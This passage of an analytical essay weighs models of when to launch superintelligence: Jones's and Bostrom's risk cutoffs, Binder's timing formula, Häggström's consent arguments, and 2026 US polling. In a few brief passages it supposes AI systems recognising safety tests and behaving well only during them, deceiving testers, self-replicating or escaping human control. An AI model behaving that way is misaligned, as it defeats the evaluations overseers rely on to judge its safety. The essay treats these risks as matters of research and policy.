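The basic argument still holds, because much depends on the size of the risk. At a 10% risk, the same ten years of spending would remove more than three percentage points, worth about $333,000 per person, and would easily pay for itself. In his 2025 talk, Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year. That is roughly $300 a year per American, so ten years of spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. AI companies have too little reason to spend this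 much themselves, since most of the people they would protect are not their customers or shareholders. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer than Jones. They break the risk into four questions: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over the important decisions, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether people would be unable to correct its goals if they went wrong later. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is

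0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%.

They apply the bottleneck argument to decisions, so in their model explosive growth requires the AI takeover. Avoiding the takeover would then mean giving up real wealth, though the loss would matter less than it sounds because additional wealth improves people's lives less the richer they are.

In the preferred case, risk aversion is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner should go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner should go ahead only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility instead, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45%.

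The 0.28% depends less on risk aversion than on how highly the model values life today. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For an average American, subsistence would then be about a dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. With Jones's value, their model would give an acceptable risk of about 16%. Jones's value is easier to defend because it comes from what people actually pay to avoid danger, although they pay to avoid small personal risks, not the end of humanity.

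Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people would pay to make the AI safe. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so losing seven-eighths of it is much like reaching each level of wealth seven years later, although people would be very poor at first. On this reading, the result supports waiting several years for a safer system, even if the planner values wealth highly.

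### Objections to the models

Modeling society as a single planner ignores large differences between people. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the poorer person gains from starting it, while the richer person would refuse even at a 1% risk. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads could make the choice, and that their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. We also can't determine from an average whether anyone has the right to accept the risk for others.

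Jones's cutoffs don't depend on the risk rates he invented, but using them still requires an estimate of the real risk. Estimates run from well under 1% to over 90%, so people who disagree about the danger can accept the same cutoff, whether 6% or 30%, and still reach opposite conclusions. The cutoffs are still useful because they show which disagreements matter. The economics will rarely change the mind of someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or 90%, but the prospects for treating ageing could decide the matter for someone who puts it at 10% or 20%.

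The models also assume that the world is safe without the risky technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025) object that if dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation is dangerous too. Growth can speed up the invention of protections, and it makes people rich enough to pay for them. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good reason not to stop technological progress altogether, but AI short of superintelligence could supply much of that growth.

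A deeper objection is that Jones treats extinction like the same number of separate deaths. In his model, 800 million certain deaths are as bad as a 10% chance that all eight billion people die. But after 800 million deaths, more than seven billion people would survive to have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Jones accepts that many people think the two should not count equally, and that their view would lower the cutoffs. Individual mortality and extinction risk are easy to merge because, as *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains, economists have derived the same form of discounting from both.

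The strength of this objection depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, death from cancer and death from AI are much the same loss to the person who dies, so trading one for the other makes some sense. The trade is much worse on the impersonal view than Jones's cutoffs suggest, because his discounting gives distant lives almost no weight. The objection most weakens the cutoffs near 30%, because these come mainly from weighing ordinary deaths against extinction.

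*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good after AGI. None of these models would show a loss if people lived for centuries in great comfort but no longer had any say in how the world was run.

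## How long to wait for a safer superintelligence

The world could wait while researchers made superintelligence safer, instead of launching it at once or giving it up for good. Bostrom models how long that wait should be, counting only the interests of people already alive.

The patient in his surgery analogy has advanced coronary artery disease and can expect to live for several more months without a bypass operation. The risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day, but it adds up. The operation is far more dangerous than a day of waiting, but success would bring many years of better health. A more skilful surgeon may also become available later, so the patient has to decide both whether and when to have the operation.

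The analogy makes the decision seem more urgent than it is by his own numbers, because the patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. A successful launch gives everyone a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years, and a failed one kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

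(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who has written about the paper, agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds an aligned superintelligence.

The 97% cutoff doesn't mean that people should accept a 97% risk when waiting would lower it. A patient who is sure to die within weeks might agree to an operation that kills 97% of patients, but not if a surgeon with a 20% death rate could do it a few days later.

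### When waiting stops paying

The timing model uses four quantities. The yearly mortality hazard is m₀ before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). P is the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces P. If P falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.

Waiting one more year gives each person another year of ordinary life. It also makes the launch safer, which raises their life expectancy by about r × P × 1,400 years. But they may die during that year and lose the chance at the long life, which reduces their life expectancy by m₀ × (1 − P) × 1,400 years.

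At a risk of 50%, the extra year gains about 75 years of expected life and costs 17.5, so it is better to wait. At a risk of 10%, it gains about 16 and costs 31.5, so it is better to launch. The gain and the cost are equal when

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With 10% progress a year, this threshold is about 19%. Waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above that. If the risk starts at P₀, the best wait is ln(P₀ / threshold) / r years. The table gives the best wait for several rates of progress.

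| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These figures match Bostrom's published figures, except that he gives 14.3 years instead of 31 for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. That looks like a mistake, since his formula gives 31.

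The wait for superintelligence should be longest when research is making it safer slowly, but by enough to be worth waiting for. If research makes it safer very quickly, people don't need to wait long. If research makes hardly any difference, they have little reason to wait unless the risk is enormous.

In the model, if the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting nine years raises that to about 910. During the wait, 21% of the people now alive die, and the rest then face a 19% chance of extinction.

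### How much depends on the death rate

Bostrom's formula also shows what would happen if people began to live longer without superintelligence, though the calculations here are not in his paper. They assume that mortality falls at once, and that the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Mortality without superintelligence | Threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| As Bostrom assumes | 19% | 9 years |
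| Halved | 10% | 15 years |
| Down by 90% | 1.7% | 32 years |
| Equal to a healthy 20-year-old's | 0% | As long as any risk remains |

In the last case, superintelligence can't lengthen anyone's life, so in a model that counts only years of life there is no reason to take any risk for it.

The formula also shows that the model's hazard of 2.5% a year is too high for a short wait. In a world of eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but the model spreads deaths evenly from the start, while most of today's population will die several decades from now. The model therefore makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

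Whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die in that year. If the death rate is 1%, which allows for people growing older during the wait, the threshold drops from 19% to about 8%. A starting risk of 50% then justifies waiting about 17 years instead of nine, and a starting risk of 20% justifies waiting almost nine years instead of eight months. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore be more patient than the basic model implies.

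### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

If people discount the future by 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best wait, because centuries of extra life count for less relative to the years people already expect to have.

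Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which strengthens the case for launching sooner, but only to a limited extent. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should still wait about three and a half years, because a hasty launch could destroy their only chance at it.

He then adds risk aversion about length of life, so that an extra decade is worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. At the level of risk aversion he takes from health economics, doubling a person's life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so that person would risk immediate death for a doubled life if the chance of death was below 40%. Many people would probably want much better odds, which would mean longer waits.

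The next table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Model | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

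None of these changes makes the wait very long or removes it when the risk starts at 50%. But under all of them, there is still at least a 15% chance that everyone dies.

### Pausing just before the launch

In the models so far, Bostrom assumes that safety research progresses at a steady rate and that someone could launch superintelligence today. He then drops both assumptions and divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers have a system capable enough to launch, and the second is a deliberate pause before they launch it at scale.

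He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, because researchers could study the actual system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, then at 25% for a year, then at 5% or 10% for five years, and at 2% after that. A risk of 50% would fall to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, and then, at the 5% rate, to only about 20% over the next five years.

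If the system is ready today, the best pause under these assumptions is 1.3 years when the risk is 50% or 20%, and 3.6 months when it is 5%. The best pauses in his results often last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends on his guess that the most useful safety work will take a little over a year. If it took ten years, the best pause could be much longer.

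In the model, it can also be better to build the system sooner, because time is so valuable once it exists. Suppose the system would normally be ready in 20 years, and the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to pause for 11 months when the system is ready and launch at a risk of about 10%. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. People alive today would accept an extra 16 percentage points of extinction risk to get their longer lives nearly 20 years sooner.

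Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly to reach the necessary capability, then take care over the final step. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Safety tests could help to decide when a pause should end. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its true risk then. The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the first test. If the system passes that test, the developers should lower their estimate to about 24%, and if it fails, they should raise it to about 64%.

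A launch date fixed in advance can't be adjusted in light of such evidence. With tests, the average wait in one scenario is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1% and almost nine years if it is 99%. But the benefits are modest. In that scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but brings the launch forward by two years.

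The model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail the tests more often. If dangerous systems could recognise the tests and behave well during them, a pass would be weak evidence of safety, and developers who trusted it might launch too early.

### Objections on LessWrong

Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI, and answered many of his critics there, several of whom attacked the 97% figure. A footnote in the paper allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, so one commenter imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find this deal horrifying, but the simplest model treats it as equal to a 97% chance of extinction. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the chance of extinction is worse, because the 3% who survive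 the deal could have children.

Bostrom replied that the figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people at random might be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the deal would leave people with very unequal lives.

He is right that he never recommended accepting 97%, but his more careful models have the same problem. A 19% chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as killing about 1.5 billion people. A launch would also be a decision made by particular people, not simply a matter of letting technology advance.

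The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that while concern for children favours a later launch, concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI could help people understand the world. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

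He also said that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He wanted to work out what it implies because it might be one part of a more complicated ethical view.

Another critic thought that this choice of view decided the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of living forever. Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born thousands of years from now. The critic replied that almost any politician would think it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. That seems right, so a model of what existing people want should give some weight to humanity's survival.

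Giving even modest weight to future generations makes the acceptable wait much longer. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death. A superintelligence, or a few people who controlled one, might keep everyone else alive in misery. If such a life also lasted 1,400 years, and each year of it were as bad as an ordinary year is good, each percentage point of that risk would do twice as much harm as a percentage point of extinction risk. Extinction would replace a long good life with nothing, while this outcome would replace it with an equally long bad one. On the other hand,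 Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. His models include neither this possibility nor a fate worse than death.

Some critics called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but said that his fuller models would not always favour launching immediately, even with lifespans of a billion years. With 3% discounting, an endless life is worth only about 2% more than one of 1,400 years, so the exact figure hardly matters in those models. It matters more in the simplest model, where a longer life after launch always raises the cutoff.

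### Lesser AI as a third option

The main models leave out the possibility that AI short of superintelligence could treat ageing. Bostrom accepts that an earlier medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait, but he never estimates how likely one is, as a LessWrong commenter complained. Most of his tables therefore describe a world in which people either launch superintelligence or die at the usual age.

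In his replies on the forum, Bostrom adds that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. Such progress has been slow, but AI might speed it up even without superintelligence, and he gives this as another reason for any pause to come late. He says much the same about cryonics, which is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. He thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve enough of a person to allow revival, but almost nobody uses them.

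The third option makes a large difference even in the simplest model. Suppose lesser AI will give everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old in 20 years, and the world never builds superintelligence. At a death rate of 2.5% a year until then, someone alive today can expect about 865 more years. Launching superintelligence now gives a longer life expectancy only if the extinction risk is below 38%, compared with 97% if the death rate would otherwise stay at 2.5%. At the more realistic initial death rate of 1% a year, the cutoff with lesser AI is about 17%.

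These cutoffs are close to the share of people who would die before the treatments arrived, 39% in the first case and 18% in the second. Saving those people is roughly all that superintelligence could add to life expectancy if lesser AI would reach the same goal later. If lesser AI had only a 50% chance of ever succeeding, the cutoff at the 1% death rate would be about 57%.

That last figure still comes from comparing launching now with never launching. The world would do better to spend some years finding out whether AI short of superintelligence can treat ageing. If it failed, people could still launch a safer superintelligence later, but nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. The main harm of waiting would be to those who died in the meantime. The old and the ill would therefore have good reason to want an earlier launch, and giving priority to the worse off would make the best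 waiting time shorter.

### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse than a delay. Bostrom argued this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), long before his paper on timing. Advanced technology could let enormous numbers of people live good lives across many galaxies, so every year of delay loses a great deal of possible happiness. But the galaxies will last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years, starting it ten million years late would lose only 1% of it, so any shorter delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

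The main reason to hurry is then that something else might destroy humanity during the wait. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs only these two dangers. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, s, until it launches a superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, humanity is safe and fulfils its potential, and if it fails, humanity dies out. The best time to launch is when one more year of safety research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the year's background risk would lower the chance of surviving to launch. If the risk from superintelligence falls steadily at rate r, that happens when

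P = s / (s + r).

This is almost the same as the formula for people alive today, but it uses humanity's chance of extinction instead of one person's chance of death. At a background risk of 0.1% a year and 10% progress, the threshold is about 1%. Ord's estimate of 9% a century from causes other than AI implies a similar background risk. With the superforecasters' much lower estimate, the threshold would be about 0.07%.

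The next table compares three launch dates if the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. It uses Bostrom's mortality hazards and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

| | Launch now | After 9 years | After 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| Remaining life expectancy of people alive today | 700 years | 910 years | 565 years |
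| Chance that humanity survives | 50% | 81% | 95% |

Waiting about nine years is best for people alive today, while waiting 38 years is best for humanity's survival. Either wait gives humanity a better chance of survival than launching superintelligence now. But the longer wait reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by an average of 345 years, or more than a third.

Binder's model also shows how an actor that cares mainly about its own survival could endanger everyone else. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch a superintelligence once the risk from doing so fell to about 9%. Humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%.

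In this model, the world should always launch superintelligence eventually, because even a small constant risk would destroy humanity in the end. But, as with ageing, AI short of superintelligence might change that. If better vaccines, cleaner air and fewer weapons brought the background risk close to zero, the threshold would approach zero too, and humanity could wait as long as research kept making superintelligence safer.

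Thorstad, who doubts that AI agents would seek power, is also sceptical of the huge values people place on preventing extinction. If each century carries the same existential risk, q, and each century that humanity survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is v × (1 − q) / q. Removing all of this century's risk would raise it to v / q, a gain of v, or one century's worth of value. The gain is limited because later dangers would probably destroy humanity anyway.

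At a risk of 9% a century, humanity could expect to last about 1,100 years. Avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk would then justify a delay of about 11 years, not ten million. The larger figure holds only if existential risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there for millions of years. Some people think an aligned superintelligence would make that happen. If so, the future after a successful launch could be immensely valuable, but that strengthens the case for getting the launch right, not for launching quickly.

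Another objection is that trillions of possible people would always outweigh everyone now alive. One LessWrong commenter who favours faster AI development called this a "ghastly moral stance". Someone can reject that conclusion and still care enough about humanity's survival to accept, for example, the 10% sacrifice described above.

### AI successors

Some people think that human extinction would not end everything of value. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". If machines replaced us but went on to have rich and happy lives, the result might be a partial success on the impersonal view. Extinction would be no less bad on the person-affecting view, because the people who die lose just as much whatever the machines do afterwards.

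Let a be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a fraction of the value of a good human future. In Binder's model, the threshold then becomes

P = s / (s + r) × 1 / (1 − a).

If a is 50%, the threshold rises from about 1% to 2%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 50% falls from 38 years to 31. If a is 90%, the threshold is about 9% and the wait is 16 years. So the prospect of AI successors justifies a much earlier launch only if their future would be nearly as good as ours.

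There is little reason to be confident of that. An AI that escaped human control might not be conscious, in which case nobody would enjoy its achievements. Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand could spread across the galaxy without creating anything worthwhile. Conscious machines might suffer, which could make *a* negative. The threshold would then be below 1%, and humanity should wait longer than if the machines were worth nothing.

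Someone who would welcome AI successors still has a reason to wait, because nobody yet knows how to make sure they would be conscious, happy or kind. To do that, researchers would have to learn how to give an AI the values they intend, and they have to solve the same problem to keep people alive.

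## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without asking would do wrong even if the odds were excellent. Models like his and Jones's calculate when launching superintelligence would be a good bet on average, but they don't cover who has the right to make that bet. A launch would expose eight billion people to the risk, and a handful of people might make the decision.

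### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives. As they reach a canal, the bridge begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

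Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release the new model GPT-5. He thinks Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back, because nobody knew how likely a disaster was, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he would put at risk.

The example is weaker evidence that consent matters than it seems, because the jump would be a terrible bet even if every passenger agreed to it. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by nearly five months, far more than the five minutes saved. Advanced AI might offer people centuries. In a closer comparison, one passenger would be bleeding to death and the hospital would be across the canal. The driver might then be right to jump, but should still ask the other passengers, because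 they would be risking their lives for someone else.

The nearest historical precedent is the first nuclear test. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The test had taken place in July 1945. The project was secret, so the rest of the world had no say. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that at the time.

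Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said these risks needed more research. OpenAI released GPT-4, and later GPT-5, without catastrophe. That is weak evidence that the decisions were sound, because even if a release carried a 2% risk of extinction, people would survive it 98% of the time.

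### The Faust parameter

Nobody can avoid every risk of causing a catastrophe, so people have to decide how much risk is too much. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

In his blog post *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. His own is 2%. He argues that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. A Faust parameter is a personal judgement, unlike Jones's risk cutoff, which comes from a model. Aaronson's 2% is well below the 30% that Jones's model allows if superintelligence halves mortality, but it still means an average of 160 million deaths.

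Häggström considers a far smaller risk, one in a million. That would mean 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If the loss also included the people who might live on Earth in the future, 10¹⁶ by one of Bostrom's estimates, the average would be ten billion. Häggström takes these calculations seriously but doesn't think they settle the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers can make almost any action look forbidden, including crossing the street. He also thinks the argument can now be made without counting future generations, since people alive today may be in danger within a few years.

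He doesn't state his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he argues that their present tests can't do this. Testers can't try every situation the model will meet, and a capable model might deceive them. They also have to run the model to test it, which could be dangerous.

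Accepting a 2% risk for every new model is much more dangerous than accepting it once. If each release carries a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. That is 82% after ten releases, 49% after 35 and 13% after a hundred. Several companies release models every year, so it might not take long to reach 35. Keeping the total risk at 2% over 35 releases would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700 per release.

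This calculation assumes the risks are independent, which they may not be. If the danger comes from a flaw in an alignment method that every company uses, 35 releases could share a single 2% risk. Minor updates might add almost no risk, while much more capable models might add more than 2%. Aaronson avoids the problem by applying his 2% to AI development as a whole. A regulator who judged each release separately could approve them all and still allow a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

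### Why medical consent does not carry over

Before an operation, doctors explain the risks, and the patient can refuse. Häggström would like something similar for AI, but he accepts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that hardly any large project would go ahead if everyone affected could veto it. Even if only one person in a billion objected to superintelligence, there would be eight vetoes. But Hansson thinks anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

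Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue that voters understood well. He thinks the companies would need this consent even if extinction were impossible, because their success would disrupt every part of the job market and transform society. In a 2026 essay on Bostrom's paper, he goes further and asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

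The same essay objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. Bostrom's defence is that he works out what would be in people's interests and does not recommend a policy. He also notes that people can misunderstand their own interests. Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish, and that overriding people's wishes for the sake of their supposed real interests is paternalism.

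Häggström is right that a favourable calculation gives nobody permission to act on it. But people need information to give informed consent, and Bostrom's tables provide some of it, much as a hospital's survival rates help a patient decide whether to have surgery.

Voting would not fully solve the problem either. If 60% of the world's people voted to launch, 3.2 billion would face a risk they had never agreed to. A US election would give only about 4% of the people at risk a say. Children could not vote, though they have the most years to lose. A fair vote would still make the decision far more legitimate than one taken by a company's board, even if it fell short of Hansson's standard.

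### People who cannot wait

A decision not to launch also affects people who never agreed to it. If the world votes to wait, a woman may die of a cancer that superintelligence could have cured. Bostrom stresses that forgoing superintelligence carries its own risks.

The woman has a strong claim to take risks with her own life, for example by trying an untested drug. But building superintelligence would put everyone else at risk too. Waiting would leave her with a disease she already has, whereas a failed launch would kill people who were well. This difference matters to those who think killing is worse than failing to save. Those who think the two are equally bad will see an imposition either way and want to compare the number of deaths.

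Even people who agree on all the numbers may want different launch dates. Suppose the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, each person cares only about their own life expectancy, and anyone's chance of dying doubles every eight years. Bostrom's model implies that an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch in about three months, at a risk of 49%. A 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying this year should want to wait about 21 years, until the risk is about 5%, by which time the 85-year-old would almost certainly be dead.

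Bostrom argues that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable generally have most to gain from an early launch. They have less to lose if it fails, and the old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. Many philosophers think helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. On this view, the interests of these groups should count for more, which favours an earlier launch.

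Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their youth is not a reason for them to favour a later launch. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

It is less obvious whether old people are worse off than young ones. They have fewer years left, but have already had more. Bostrom doesn't think that years already lived should weaken someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. It seems wrong to him to give the dose to the 10-year-old merely because the child has lived less. If the total length of a life matters, the two have equal claims.

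Others hold that about seventy years make a full life, and that living much longer adds little. Bostrom compares such a life to a cup that can hold no more. If this view were right, people would gain less from superintelligence, and the young would deserve priority because they might die before living a full life. The best launch date would then be much later.

Bostrom answers that people who say this are probably thinking of the illness, loneliness and dependence that now come with old age. With health, friends and an interesting world, an 80-year-old might have as much reason to go on living as anyone else. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time.

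The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it also suggests that they would be unwilling to risk them for better health alone. They might accept the risk for several more centuries of life, but they weren't offered that choice. If relatives and other representatives misjudge what one patient wants, company executives will probably be worse at judging what eight billion strangers want.

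Giving priority to the worse off may also favour caution more than Bostrom suggests. He identifies the worse off by what would happen to people without superintelligence. If we judge instead by how lives actually turn out, a failed launch would put an enormous number of people among the worse off, including every child it killed. We can also help the poor without risking extinction, for example by paying for existing medicines.

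### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

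Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% chose to slow down, and 86% separately supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits.

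Support for a halt is higher when the question is about superintelligence itself. In Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), based on interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just under two-thirds backed a pause on superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Technology companies came fourth among respondents' choices of who should make decisions about such AI. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. But in the Quinnipiac poll, too, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

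In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed law that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds supported it. Because the proposal combines a ban with a temporary pause, the poll doesn't show how many people want superintelligence banned permanently.

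Answers to questions about extinction depend heavily on wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably give that answer. When a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 asked whether extinction from AI was likely, 27% said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, though many people chose a neutral answer when they could. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were neutral.

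These polls give reason to doubt that the companies have the public's consent, but they don't show that people would refuse Bostrom's gamble. The questions described here measure worry, trust and the speed people would prefer, not whether they would accept a stated risk of extinction in exchange for a much longer life. Häggström expects that most people would dismiss such an offer with an obscenity, even at a risk of 1%. He may be right, but a survey could easily test this, ideally in many countries and with separate results for seriously ill people.

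There is also little sign yet of the election he wants. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. The poll came before the warnings from AI company staff that autumn, so the issue may since have become more important to voters. It may also be dividing them by party. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

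### What the developers believe

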